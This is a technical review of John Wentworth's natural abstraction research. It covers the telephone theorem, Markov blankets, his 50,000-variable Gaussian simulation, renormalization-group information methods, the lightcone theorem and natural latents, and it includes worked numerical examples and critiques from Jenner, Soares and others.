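A reader of Wentworth's essay objected that most communication is unlike the game of telephone because people can recover lost information. Someone who mishears can ask again, perhaps a month later. Someone else may have an insight, lose it, have it again and then write a book. The reader argued that in such cases later layers regain information that earlier ones lost, so requiring every layer to carry it is too strong.

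This can't happen if the layers are true Markov blankets. By the data processing inequality, no layer reveals more about M_0 than an earlier layer does, so any information about M_0 in a later layer was also in every layer before it. The listener's memory in the reader's example is therefore not a blanket.

For example, suppose a speaker knows the result of a fair coin toss, and a listener who asks about it has a one in ten chance of mishearing the answer. The answer gives the listener 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A week later the listener asks again, with the same independent chance of mishearing, and the two answers together provide 0.74 bits. The extra information came from the speaker's memory, which held the full bit all week. Any set of variables that separates the toss from the second conversation has to include that memory.

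The lost insight works similarly. If the evidence that prompted it still exists, that evidence is part of the layer. If the insight is a mathematical theorem, there is no information to transmit, in the information-theoretic sense, because a theorem is true in every possible state of the world and so has zero entropy. Only facts such as who proved it first are uncertain, and rediscovering the theorem doesn't recover them.

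This reply preserves the theorem but makes it less useful. A blanket has to include every notebook and brain through which the information might return, and mutual information includes whatever someone could work out from all of them together. Suppose someone hides a bit by generating a random second bit, the key, and recording only whether the two are equal. The key goes to London and the record to Sydney. Together they reveal the hidden bit completely, but neither reveals anything about it alone. A layer that includes both cities holds the full bit, although nobody in either city can learn anything about it. The reader was right to distinguish information that is present from information that anyone can recover, because the theorem is only about the first.

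Error correction can greatly extend how long information lasts. Suppose each layer holds a large number of copies of a bit. Each new copy takes the majority value of three randomly chosen old ones, and then flips with probability 0.05. If a fraction p of one layer is wrong, the fraction in the next is about

0.05 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³)

Starting from perfect copies, this settles at about 0.059, whereas without the vote it would drift to one half. Evans and colleagues describe a classic result of this kind. John von Neumann proved that circuits built from unreliable gates can compute any function of their input bits with a fixed better-than-even chance of success, if the gates' error rate is low enough.

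With a fixed, finite number of copies, however, there is some chance at each layer that enough of them flip together to change the majority. Over infinitely many layers this happens repeatedly, so the information falls to zero in the limit. But the typical number of layers before the majority flips grows exponentially with the number of copies, so a carefully maintained archive could preserve a text for longer than anyone needs it, even though the text is lost in the limit.

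### Starlight and a picture seen from afar

The reader who raised the starlight objection also gave the example of a century-old photograph of a star ten light years away, which carries information across 110 years in what seem to be two hops. The answer again depends on what the layers include. A shell halfway to the star is a blanket only if it includes the light passing through it, whether or not anyone is there to see that light. Similarly, every moment of the photograph's century in a drawer is a layer, and damp could have ruined the photograph at any of them.

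Still, a telescope samples only a small patch of a shell of starlight. The same mirror collects a hundredth of the light at ten times the distance, so the image gets worse even if the shell as a whole has lost nothing. Another reader similarly observed that a picture gradually loses its details as you walk away from it, and thought it made more sense to ask how far information travels, in orders of magnitude, than whether it reaches infinity.

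### Useful information has a finite range

Jenner and colleagues made this last point one of their main criticisms. The speed at which a gear rotates matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise makes it irrelevant in another galaxy or at the heat death of the universe. If abstractions were only the information that survives in the infinite limit, they would exclude the gear's rotation and most of the things people have words for.

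Soares made the complaint more harshly in the discussion of his review, writing that the telephone theorem covers only the infinite case and that its result there isn't the limit of anything sensible about finite cases. He had the same objection to a related theorem of Wentworth's about information repeated across many variables, which requires infinitely many of them. Soares wanted to use it to understand concepts such as "window", but there are only finitely many windows. He noted that physicists often use equations that work well in finite approximations and leave the infinite case to mathematicians, while Wentworth was doing the reverse.

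This is fair to the theorem as Wentworth stated it, but the argument behind it does yield a finite result. Take any two layers a and b, with b farther out, and let δ be the number of bits about M_0 lost between them. By the bookkeeping identity, δ equals I(M_0;M_a | M_b), which is the average information divergence between the posteriors that the two layers give for M_0. A standard inequality due to Mark Pinsker then limits how much the posteriors can disagree. On average, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event is at most

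√(δ ln 2 / 2)

If δ is 0.001 bits, this is about 0.019. So an approximate constraint holds over any stretch where little information is lost, without taking a limit. The result doesn't show where such stretches are, or whether any information is left when one begins.

Wentworth agreed in 2023 that finite approximations were the right approach and said he had been working on them for months. He conceded that the finite case was harder than he had expected when he wrote most of the essays under review. He later addressed this with natural latents, a formulation designed to tolerate approximation.

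### Plateaus

Jenner and colleagues suggest looking for plateaus in the information curve, where I(M_0;M_n) hardly falls as n grows. A variant of the two-bit chain shows why. At each step, one bit flips with probability 0.1 and the other with probability one in a million, so neither is copied perfectly.

| Steps | Bits left in the fast-flipping bit | Bits left in the slow-flipping bit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
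| 1 | 0.531 | 1.000 | 1.531 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 1.008 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| 100,000 | 0.000 | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Although no information survives in the limit, the plateau near one bit shows that anyone between about ten and several thousand steps away would do well to track the slow bit and ignore the fast one. The gear's rotation is presumably like the slow bit.

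A plateau has to extend over a substantial range of distances, because drawing the layers closer together can make the information loss per step arbitrarily small. Two shells of air very close together hold nearly the same information about a toaster. A small loss between one foot and a hundred feet would be much stronger evidence of a plateau.

Not every system has a plateau. The one in the table exists because the two flip rates differ by a factor of 100,000. If the chain had many bits, with flip rates spread evenly across the orders of magnitude in between, the total would fall steadily with each tenfold increase in distance. Jenner and colleagues ask whether the world is more like the first case, with clearly separate levels of abstraction, or the second, where each level blends into the next. That is an empirical question, and the telephone theorem is compatible with either answer.

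Wentworth also described to them a version that needs no chain of blankets. Start with n variables that jointly carry information about a target Y. Remove them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The losses can't add up to more than H(Y), so at least one of them is no larger than H(Y)/n. Every variable remaining at that step is dispensable, because removing any one of them would lose no more than that. For example, with 1,000 sensors and an eight-bit target, at some step removing any one of the remaining sensors would reduce the information about the target by at most 0.008 bits.

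The hypothesis is that interesting abstractions are found at such plateaus, but the guaranteed plateau may contain no information about the target. Suppose eight of the sensors each report a different bit of the target and the other 992 report noise. The procedure removes the eight useful sensors first, so only noise remains when it reaches the plateau.

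## Whether the information that survives is a small summary

The natural abstraction hypothesis requires that some information survives over long distances and that this information fits in a summary much smaller than the system it came from. People discussing this often confuse the Markov blanket between two regions, the information that crosses it, and a compact summary of that information.

### Blankets, information and summaries

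If B is a blanket between X and Y, the data processing inequality gives I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;B). No variable can hold more information about something else than its own entropy, so

I(X;Y) ≤ H(B)

This bound holds for every blanket between X and Y, so the blanket with the least entropy gives the tightest one. For example, if the only link between two rooms is a single yes-or-no message, the rooms share at most one bit of information, whatever else they contain.

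The bound can be very loose. Suppose an object consists of 1,000 independent fair bits, and each layer around it copies all of them from the layer before, flipping each with probability 0.1. Every layer is a blanket with an entropy of 1,000 bits, but layer 20 holds only about 0.1 bits of information about the object.

Even that tenth of a bit can't be fully captured in a small summary, because changing any one of the object's bits would slightly change the probabilities for layer 20. The best possible forecast therefore requires all 1,000 bits, and keeping only half of them would lose half the information. Conversely, a one-dimensional summary, such as a single length known to twelve digits, can carry about 40 bits.

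The hypothesis concerns the number of dimensions in the summary, which is not quite the same as the size of the blanket or the amount of information. Wentworth tried to measure the number of dimensions directly.

### A simulation with 50,000 variables

In April 2021, Wentworth's *Computing Natural Abstractions* reported a simulation of a large linear-Gaussian causal graph. Each variable was a weighted sum of its parents plus independent, normally distributed noise. He suggested picturing a solid object whose small pieces push on one another elastically while a heat bath jostles them.

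The graph had 50,000 variables, joined in a Delaunay triangulation, which connects points scattered on a plane into a mesh of triangles. He chose this structure because most pairs of points are far apart, as in physical space. The weights on the arrows were random, with a variance of 2/3.

He then picked three neighbourhoods at random. The first two contained 109 and 129 variables. He calculated the covariance between every variable in one and every variable in the other, then applied a singular value decomposition to the resulting matrix to find what the two had in common. This finds a weighted sum of the variables in each neighbourhood such that the two sums vary together as strongly as possible, then a second pair of sums, and so on. The singular values are the covariances of these pairs. In a Gaussian system, the summary needs as many variables as there are nonzero singular values.

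| Pair of sums | Singular value, neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Singular value, neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 599,000 | 750,000,000,000 |
| 2nd | 122 | 58,800,000,000 |
| 3rd | 0.19 | 251,000,000 |
| 4th | 0.0010 | 2,240 |
| 5th | 0.00020 | 14.6 |
| 6th | 0.000011 | 2.5 |
| 7th | 0.0000053 | 0.10 |
| 8th | 0.0000000005 | 0.018 |

Rounding errors make the smallest values unreliable, so Wentworth usually trusts only values above about a hundred-millionth of the largest. By that standard, each comparison has about three values that are not just rounding error. He gave upper limits of seven for the first comparison and eight for the second.

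Each comparison also provides its own summary of neighbourhood 1. The two leading sums from one comparison were almost the same as those from the other, with correlations of about 0.996, so roughly the same summary was useful in two distant places. Other runs gave summaries of two, four or five variables, and the number that matched varied. The method failed mainly when two neighbourhoods overlapped or lay very close together.

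The variables on a neighbourhood's boundary form a Markov blanket, and they are the same whichever distant region one chooses. Wentworth therefore checked whether his summary was just the boundary by fixing a neighbourhood's centre and increasing its radius. The number of boundary variables grew, while the number of summary variables stayed flat.

This check matters because the blanket alone guarantees a weaker result. If B is a blanket between X and Y in a Gaussian system, their covariance matrices satisfy

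Σ_XY = Σ_XB Σ_BB⁻¹ Σ_BY

The matrix on the left therefore can't have more nonzero singular values than there are variables in B. The formula doesn't require the number to be much lower than that, so the finding of about three is additional evidence. That count is probably approximate, with the remaining singular values very small rather than exactly zero.

### How far the simulation generalises

Wentworth repeated the experiment on Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which any two variables are equally likely to be joined. With 50,000 variables and about six neighbours each, a typical pair in such a graph is only about six steps apart, whereas a planar mesh of that size is more than a hundred steps across. He expected poor results, but summaries of 10 or 12 variables were enough. However, the summaries for different distant regions matched only some of the time.

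He also had to choose the size of the weights. If they are too small, noise wipes out all information over a distance, and if they are too large, one giant component dominates the system. In both cases the summary is small for an uninteresting reason, so he set the weights at the boundary between the two. He argued that a system that abstracts well at that boundary should abstract well everywhere. That is plausible for this family of networks, but it doesn't cover networks whose weights aren't random.

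One reader pointed out that living things and machines often adjust many parameters to hold some quantity steady, and that random weights would almost never produce such coordination. For example, a refrigerator's compressor cancels the effect of a warm kitchen on the food inside. It is unclear whether systems like this would have larger or smaller summaries.

A more technical weakness is that covariances depend on the variables' scales. Suppose X and Y each have two components, and the only relationships are between the first components and between the second components:

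| Components | Standard deviation of each | Correlation | Covariance | Information shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.007 bits |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 4.5 bits |

The second covariance is a billion times smaller than the first, so Wentworth's threshold would discard it, along with nearly all the information. Canonical correlations avoid this. They come from the same kind of decomposition after rescaling each region so that all its directions vary equally, and they give the information directly:

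I(X;Y) = −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²)

Here ρᵢ is the ith canonical correlation. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) similarly ranks features by the information they carry about a chosen variable.

The example exaggerates the danger for Wentworth's network, where noise of the same size enters every variable, so no direction can have extremely small fluctuations. But his second comparison leaves some doubt. Its fourth singular value, 2,240, falls below the threshold only because the first is so large. It could be a rounding error, or it could reflect a strong correlation between sums that each fluctuate by about 50. The canonical correlations would help settle how many dimensions matter, but the rounding errors would also have to be smaller.

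### Later experiments

Wentworth expected the linear method to work on physical systems with enough friction to keep noise small. He gave it up as a general approach because it couldn't handle chaos. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022, but in *The Plan: 2022 Update* he wrote that this "basically didn't happen".

The update also mentions two experiments. In one, he and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule, but this basically did not work. In the other, he looked for abstractions that were "local" in a certain sense in a neural network that generates images, and this worked quite well. He had not written up either experiment, and he did not report how many dimensions the successful summaries had or why the Game of Life attempt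 failed, so the experiments provide little evidence about the size of the summaries.

The slides for Wentworth's talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, published by the Topos Institute, use the singular values from the simulation and draw a more cautious conclusion. They state as an empirical finding that people can choose chunks of the world so that the summaries are low-dimensional. This is weaker than the claim that every chunk has a small summary, and seems easier to defend.

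### "Basically proven"

The telephone theorem can't fill the gap left by these experiments, because it doesn't limit how much information survives. When every layer in a chain is an exact copy of the one before, no information is lost, and the deterministic constraint is that successive layers are equal. The theorem holds, but the smallest summary that carries all the surviving information is the whole message. If each layer has 1,000 bits, the theorem is compatible with any number of them, from zero to 1,000, being copied perfectly while the rest are lost to noise.

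Some physical systems copy information almost perfectly. A stack of clean glass panes transmits a detailed image from one pane to the next, so each pane carries far more information than a few numbers could. A row of weights joined by ideal, frictionless springs has as many independent patterns of vibration as it has weights, and the energy in each pattern stays constant. A physical system can therefore have many conserved quantities, unlike a box of gas, which has only a few.

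Nevertheless, Wentworth sometimes cited the telephone theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), he extended the theorem with proof sketches about information repeated across many variables. He wrote that if the proofs held up and the loopholes weren't critical, his original claim about low-dimensional summaries was "now basically proven", but he acknowledged in the same passage that he hadn't yet addressed the summary's dimension.

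Jenner and colleagues objected in 2023 that low dimension was itself the claim being made. They strongly agreed that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but thought the evidence for this came from intuition and examples rather than from the theorems. They added that some mathematical structures clearly have no such summaries, so the claim has to be specifically about our universe. If most of the information in the world were highly redundant, saying that abstractions are functions of redundant information would not be very informative.

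Wentworth basically agreed, replying that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had made too strong a claim. For some time he had thought that deterministic constraints practically implied low dimension, an intuition he took from physics. He now thought this was arguably not true in general.

### Sender and receiver

Lang observes that the theorem summarises the distant layer rather than the nearby object, which can also affect the size of the summary. In a linear-Gaussian system, the singular value decomposition gives both sides the same number of summary variables, but in other systems the two summaries can differ greatly in size.

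Suppose each of 1,000 residents of a town is for or against a new road, and someone far away hears the opinion of one resident chosen at random. One bit is enough to summarise what that person hears. But forecasting it requires knowing how many residents are in favour, which can be any number from 0 to 1,000. A small summary of what the person hears therefore doesn't imply an equally small abstraction of the town.

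Lang also noted that the theorem keeps the object fixed and varies the distant layer. An abstraction of the object should be useful for predicting many different distant things. Suppose a sorting office sends 1,000 different letters to 1,000 different towns. Only one letter is relevant to any one town, but someone interested in all the towns needs to know about every letter. Small summaries for individual destinations can therefore add up to a large one.

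Wentworth's third neighbourhood was a test of whether the summary of neighbourhood 1 would be nearly the same for both distant regions. The theorem didn't guarantee this, so the correlations of 0.996 are arguably more important than the count of about three. However, two regions are a small sample, and a stronger test would calculate one summary for many regions together.

### Compressing a block of spins

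Statistical physicists have studied a very similar problem. The renormalization group is a family of methods for describing a material at larger and larger scales by repeatedly replacing blocks of it with fewer variables. Physicists must first choose which variables to keep. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) proposed keeping those that carry the most information about distant parts of the system.

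They divided the system into a small block V, a buffer around it, and an environment E beyond the buffer. They trained a neural network to find the summary H of the block that maximises the mutual information I(H;E). The buffer corresponds to the intermediate layers in Wentworth's argument, and it filters out information that only close neighbours share. H summarises the nearby block in a way that helps to predict distant things, which is also the direction Lang wanted.

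Koch-Janusz and Ringel first tested the network on the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Given a block of four spins and one summary variable, the network learned to weight all four equally. This is the block spin that the physicist Leo Kadanoff introduced decades earlier, in which the majority direction stands for the whole block. They then repeated the compression up to four times on a 128 by 128 grid and located the temperature at which the material changes phase to within 1 percent. They estimated the exponent describing how quickly the range of correlations grows near that temperature as 1.0 ± 0.15; the exact value is 1.

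The second, harder test used the dimer model, in which dominoes cover a grid so that every point belongs to exactly one domino. The variables that matter over long distances are patterns in the arrangement of the dominoes, rather than the dominoes themselves, and these patterns behave mathematically like electric fields. The network found these fields without being given the theory. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that were strongly tied to each other but to nothing else, and the network gave them no weight. Those spins formed a regular and conspicuous pattern, but they contained no information about the environment.

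A reader asked Wentworth whether one could find the same summary by looking only at the main patterns of variation inside a neighbourhood. Wentworth thought so, if the neighbourhood was large enough to contain several pieces far apart from each other. In the dimer model, networks that learned only to reproduce the data found features orthogonal to the electric fields. So the most prominent patterns in a small block can be quite different from those that matter far away.

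None of these tests shows how small a summary can be, because Koch-Janusz and Ringel chose the number of summary variables themselves. When they allowed four variables for a block of four spins, the network assigned one to each spin and compressed nothing. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), which reviews the method, likewise treats the dimension of the summary as a setting that controls the amount of compression.

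### When one number is enough

A later paper does derive a small summary. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, considered a system on a long cylinder, with the block and the environment separated by a buffer of length L_B. They assumed that interactions have a short range and that a single feature has the longest-lasting correlations. When the buffer is long, the probability of the block's state v given the environment's state e is approximately

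P(v | e) = P(v) (1 + ε r_v r_e)

Here r_v is a single number calculated from the block, r_e is a single number calculated from the environment, and ε is the correlation between them. The block may contain any number of spins, but only r_v matters for predicting the environment. In the Ising model at its critical temperature, r_v is the magnetisation along the block's edge.

The result depends on how fast different features fade. Each feature's correlation across the buffer shrinks as e^(−2πΔL_B/L), where L is the cylinder's circumference and Δ is a constant called the feature's scaling dimension. For the critical two-dimensional Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for the magnetisation and 1 for the next feature, the local energy. The formula gives these correlations:

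| Buffer length, in circumferences | Correlation through magnetisation | Correlation through local energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.0019 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.0000035 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.0000000065 |

With a short buffer, several features of the block carry information about the environment. Once the buffer is two or three circumferences long, the block's magnetisation carries nearly all of that information, though at three circumferences the two regions share only about 0.006 bits. The shared information goes to zero as the buffer grows, so an analysis of the infinite limit would miss this reduction to a single number.

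The formula also explains why the 1,000 noisy bits had no small summary. They all faded at the same rate, and a small summary requires a few features to fade much more slowly than the rest. This condition seems a better foundation for the claim of low dimension than the telephone theorem, because it applies at finite distances and people can check it. Wentworth's simulation may have met it, although he didn't measure rates of decay.

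Gordon and colleagues checked their prediction on a small Ising cylinder, three spins around. They used the information bottleneck, a method that chooses the summary H to minimise I(V;H) − βI(H;E), where β is the weight given to each bit about the environment E relative to each bit kept about the block V. Below a critical value of β, the best summary contains no information about the block. Above it, the summary begins to track the magnetisation, and at higher thresholds it adds further features one at a time. The first threshold closely matched the theory. With this method, the size of the summary depends on β and does not have to be fixed in advance.

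The range of systems studied is still limited. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues found in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018) that, in the one-dimensional Ising chain, the environment matters only through the two spins at its inner edges. Those two spins are a blanket, so the block and the environment can't share more than two bits, however large they are. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) introduced a faster version of the neural method, and *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (2023) extended it from regular grids to arbitrary fixed graphs, which are closer to the irregular networks in Wentworth's argument. *Improving CFT Operators Using Machine Learning* (2026) applied the method to three models at their critical points. Its network output a single number, so its success shows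 that one number can be a useful summary, but not that it captures everything that matters.

A small summary also need not divide into recognisable concepts. Jenner and colleagues note that a gear's speed of rotation and its temperature are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of them, and none of the theorems singles out the familiar pair. Similarly, *Machine Learning the Operator Content of the Critical Self-Dual Ising-Higgs Gauge Model* (2023) reports that the features networks learn are generally mixtures of the quantities in the physical theory. To separate these quantities, the researchers had to use the physical model's known symmetries or make the network learn one noisy bit at a time.

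## Dependence on the choice of variables, and the move to natural latents

The information that survives over a long distance depends on which sequence of Markov blankets one chooses. For gas in a perfectly sealed and insulated box, successive moments form one sequence, and information about the gas's energy survives through all of them. Shells in the space outside the box form another sequence, and no information about the energy reaches any of them. The telephone theorem applies to both sequences, but the information that survives in the limit is different for each.

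The theorem also assumes that the world is already divided into variables. Jenner and colleagues object that changing this division can create or destroy redundant information while the world stays the same. Two crude ways to do this are adding copies of a variable to the model and merging two variables into one, but their main example uses neither.

### Two particles

In that example, two particles are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones, so the position of one reveals which side the other is on. One can describe the pair equally well by its centre of mass and separation, and these two quantities share no information.

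For example, suppose a fair coin places both particles near +10 or both near −10, and each then shifts by its own normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The two positions share almost exactly one bit of information, which is the side they are on. The centre of mass also reveals the side, but the separation depends only on the difference between the two errors, which is independent of both the side and the sum of the errors. The centre of mass and the separation therefore share zero bits. Anyone can calculate either description from the other, and physicists use both.

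Wentworth replied that the local structure of cause and effect strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. He saw no sense in variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches of space, and noted that an agent's senses won't normally mix them that way. The states within a single patch can be labelled in any way without affecting the mutual information between patches.

One reviewer remained sceptical. Describing many particles by their centre of mass and their displacements from it seemed very reasonable to him, although this mixes all of them. He also pointed out that many small changes of variable, applied one after another to overlapping neighbourhoods, add up to a change that involves many variables.

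This second point applies even when every new variable is local. Suppose 1,000 cells in a row all hold the same random bit. Someone records the first cell as it is, and for each later cell records only whether it differs from its left-hand neighbour. Each record depends on at most two adjacent cells, and together the records determine the whole row. But they consist of one random bit followed by 999 zeros, so the redundancy is gone.

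A stricter version of Wentworth's reply would rule this out by requiring the conversion to be local in both directions, because reconstructing the thousandth cell takes all 1,000 records. If reconstructing a cell took only records within a distance r of it, then anything recoverable from every block of k cells would also be recoverable from every block of k + 2r records. This requirement seems to fix which information is redundant on large scales, but it also excludes the centre of mass of a large body, which many people would call a perfectly good variable.

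### Redundant information and resampling

Wentworth's first repair, in 2022, was meant to remove the dependence on blankets. It starts with a value for every variable, then repeatedly resamples the variables one at a time, drawing each new value from that variable's distribution given all the others. Statisticians use this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to sample from complicated distributions, so they want the influence of the starting values to fade quickly. Wentworth was interested in the information that persists, and defined the redundant information in a system as the mutual information between the starting values and the values after unlimited resampling.

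If the two variables are a coin toss and a perfectly accurate record of it, redrawing either one restores its old value, because the other still holds it. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redrawn value has a one in ten chance of differing from the other variable. Repeated redraws then form a chain of noisy copies, which eventually loses all information about the original toss.

Having many variables slows the loss of information. Suppose someone measures a stick N times, with independent errors of standard deviation σ, and then alternately redraws the length from the measurements and the measurements from the length. After T rounds, the length has drifted by about σ√(2T/N). With a million measurements, the drift is about 0.014σ after 100 rounds and 1.4σ after a million, and it keeps growing. So in a finite system only exact agreement lasts forever. For the stick's length to be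 preserved too, the number of measurements has to go to infinity faster than the number of rounds. Wentworth knew that the order of the limits matters and left the details to mathematicians.

Let F be a summary of everything that resampling preserves. His main claim was that F determines the telephone limit of every infinite sequence of nested, non-overlapping blankets B₁, B₂, …, and that I(B₁;Bₙ|F) goes to zero as n grows. The same summary would therefore work for every notion of "far away".

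For the first part, suppose two successive blankets satisfy a constraint f(Bₙ) = g(Bₙ₊₁). The blankets don't overlap, so redrawing one variable changes at most one of them. The other still determines the value of the constraint, and the new draw must satisfy the constraint, so the value doesn't change.

Jenner and colleagues did not turn this sketch into a proof and were not sure it could be proved. One difficulty is that the argument assumes blankets agree exactly, whereas the telephone theorem gives agreement only in the limit. The second part, about I(B₁;Bₙ|F), also relies on a factorisation theorem, under which the resampled variables keep the structure of the original graph once the starting values are known. Wentworth told the reviewers that his proof of this theorem was incorrect.

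### The lightcone theorem

In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth avoided infinite limits by stopping the resampling after T steps. The starting values X⁰ have the same distribution as the system. Each step redraws a set of variables, no two of them adjacent in the graph, using only the current values of their neighbours. In a causal graph, parents of the same child also count as adjacent. Given X⁰, any sets of variables in the final state that are at least 2T links apart are exactly independent.

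The name comes from relativity, where an event can affect only what light from it has time to reach. Influence in the resampling process travels at most one link per step. After T steps, two variables 2T links apart depend on none of the same random draws, so any information they share must come from X⁰.

A reader objected that such a theorem only lets people discard information that could never have been relevant, whereas a useful abstraction leaves out a great deal that could have mattered but turned out to be noise. Wentworth replied that the resampling removes this second kind of information. The final state retains only part of the information in X⁰, and the lost part could have had an effect, but noise almost always wipes it out. The aim is to keep the part of X⁰ that still helps to predict the final state.

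This answers the objection to the programme, but not really the one to the theorem. X⁰ has as many variables as the system, so conditioning on it doesn't summarise the system. More resampling steps destroy more of the irrelevant detail, but guarantee independence only between variables that are farther apart. Wentworth listed two open problems: how to approximate the summary and how to represent it efficiently.

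### Natural latents

With David Lorell, Wentworth then took a more direct route and specified the properties that a good summary should have, with no graph and no resampling in the definition. A latent is a variable that a model adds to explain its observations, such as the unknown bias of a coin. In *Natural Latents*, a latent L for two observables X₁ and X₂ is natural if it satisfies two conditions, at least approximately:

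- Mediation: I(X₁;X₂|L) = 0
- Redundancy: I(L;X₂|X₁) = 0 and I(L;X₁|X₂) = 0

Mediation means that L accounts for everything the two observables have in common. Redundancy means that someone who has seen either observable learns nothing more about L from the other. In a gas at equilibrium, the pressure and temperature together form a natural latent for two chunks of gas some distance apart. The chunks are almost independent given the pressure and temperature, and either chunk is enough to estimate both quantities precisely.

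A latent of this kind is "stochastic", because L may contain randomness that neither observable reveals. In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell used a stronger, "deterministic" form of redundancy, H(L|X₁) = 0 and H(L|X₂) = 0, so each observable determines L. Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic.

The approximate versions replace zero with a small number of bits, and what counts as small depends on how much the observables share. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. The two batches share about 3.9 bits. Three candidate latents do as follows:

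| Latent | Shared information left unexplained | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | 0 bits | 0.5 bits for each batch |
| Whether the first batch has more heads or tails | 2.9 bits | 0.058 bits for the second batch |
| A constant | 3.9 bits | 0 bits |

The bias mediates perfectly, but its half-bit errors don't shrink with more flips, because doubling the data always adds about half a bit of information about the bias. The shared information does grow, reaching nearly 9 bits for batches of a million flips, so the errors matter less in proportion. *Natural Latents* gives two single flips as a case with no good natural latent, because one flip can't identify the bias. But two single flips share only 0.08 bits, so a constant satisfies the conditions to within that amount, even though it carries no information about the flips.

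For more than two observables, redundancy has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the latent can be recovered from the observables even if any one of them is left out. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* adopts the strong form, in which any one observable is enough. A thousand rolls of a die satisfy the weak form fairly well if the latent is the die's bias, but fail it badly if the latent is the exact tally of results, because the tally and 999 of the rolls together determine the last one. The tally is more precise than the bias, and its last digits contain information about individual rolls.

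### Translating between two models

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. They assume that each latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, in which case Alice has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural in the deterministic sense.

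One direction is easy to prove. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The other direction follows from a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell call "mediator determines redund", where a redund is any variable that satisfies redundancy. Let M be a mediator with I(X₁;X₂|M) ≤ ε, and let R be a variable with H(R|X₁) ≤ δ and H(R|X₂) ≤ δ. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* replaces their graphical proof with a short piece of algebra, along these lines:

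H(R|M) ≤ I(R;X₁|M) + H(R|X₁)

I(R;X₁|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₂)

Hence H(R|M) ≤ ε + 2δ. If information about R is available on both sides, and everything the two sides share passes through M, then M must also contain that information. In the coin example, the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the first batch's majority. Considering the errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

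A natural latent is therefore a function of every mediator, and every redund is a function of the natural latent. Any two natural latents for the same observables thus determine each other, which is the uniqueness result of *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. The older theorem for stochastic latents is weaker because it also assumes that the two latents are independent given the data, as *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* makes explicit.

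Wentworth and Lorell use this to explain why scientific concepts might survive a change of theory, and why people and AI systems might understand each other's concepts. The guarantee tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they found that it can fail if the two agents' predictions are only approximately the same. It also shows only that a translation exists, not that it can be computed in practice. Jenner and colleagues had already raised this problem for the earlier theorems. Their example was a scrambling function that is easy to apply but practically impossible to undo, so that the scrambled message contains all the original information but nobody can use it.

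The theorem also doesn't settle the choice of variables, because Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. For the two particles, the side is a natural latent between the positions. If the variables are instead the centre of mass and the separation, which are independent, the natural latent is a constant. The definition removes the need to choose blankets, but choosing the observables still relies on Wentworth's locality argument.

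### Natural latents at a finite distance

Natural latents improve on the telephone theorem by applying at finite distances. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of timescale separation in a Markov chain. After some number of steps, one component of the state has almost certainly stayed the same, while the rest is almost independent of its starting value. The conserved component is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and the later one.

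The chain with a fast-flipping bit and a slow-flipping bit has this property. If L is the initial value of the slow bit, the mediation error is the information left in the fast bit, and the redundancy error is the information the slow bit has lost. Between about 10 and 1,000 steps, neither error exceeds about 0.01 bits. This range is the plateau in the information curve, and the two conditions also identify the variable responsible for it.

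### From stochastic to deterministic latents

Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones give a stronger guarantee, so it would be useful to know that a deterministic one exists wherever a stochastic one does. For instance, a room's temperature may determine both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. The exact temperature can't be recovered from either. But if both change at nearly the same temperature, whether the room is above or below it can almost be recovered from either one.

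When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is simple. The joint probabilities of X₁ and X₂ can be written as a table. A natural latent exists only if the table splits into blocks that share no rows or columns, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent, and a stochastic one is this label with independent noise added. This requirement also makes exact natural latents rare. If every combination of values is possible, there is only one block, so a natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent.

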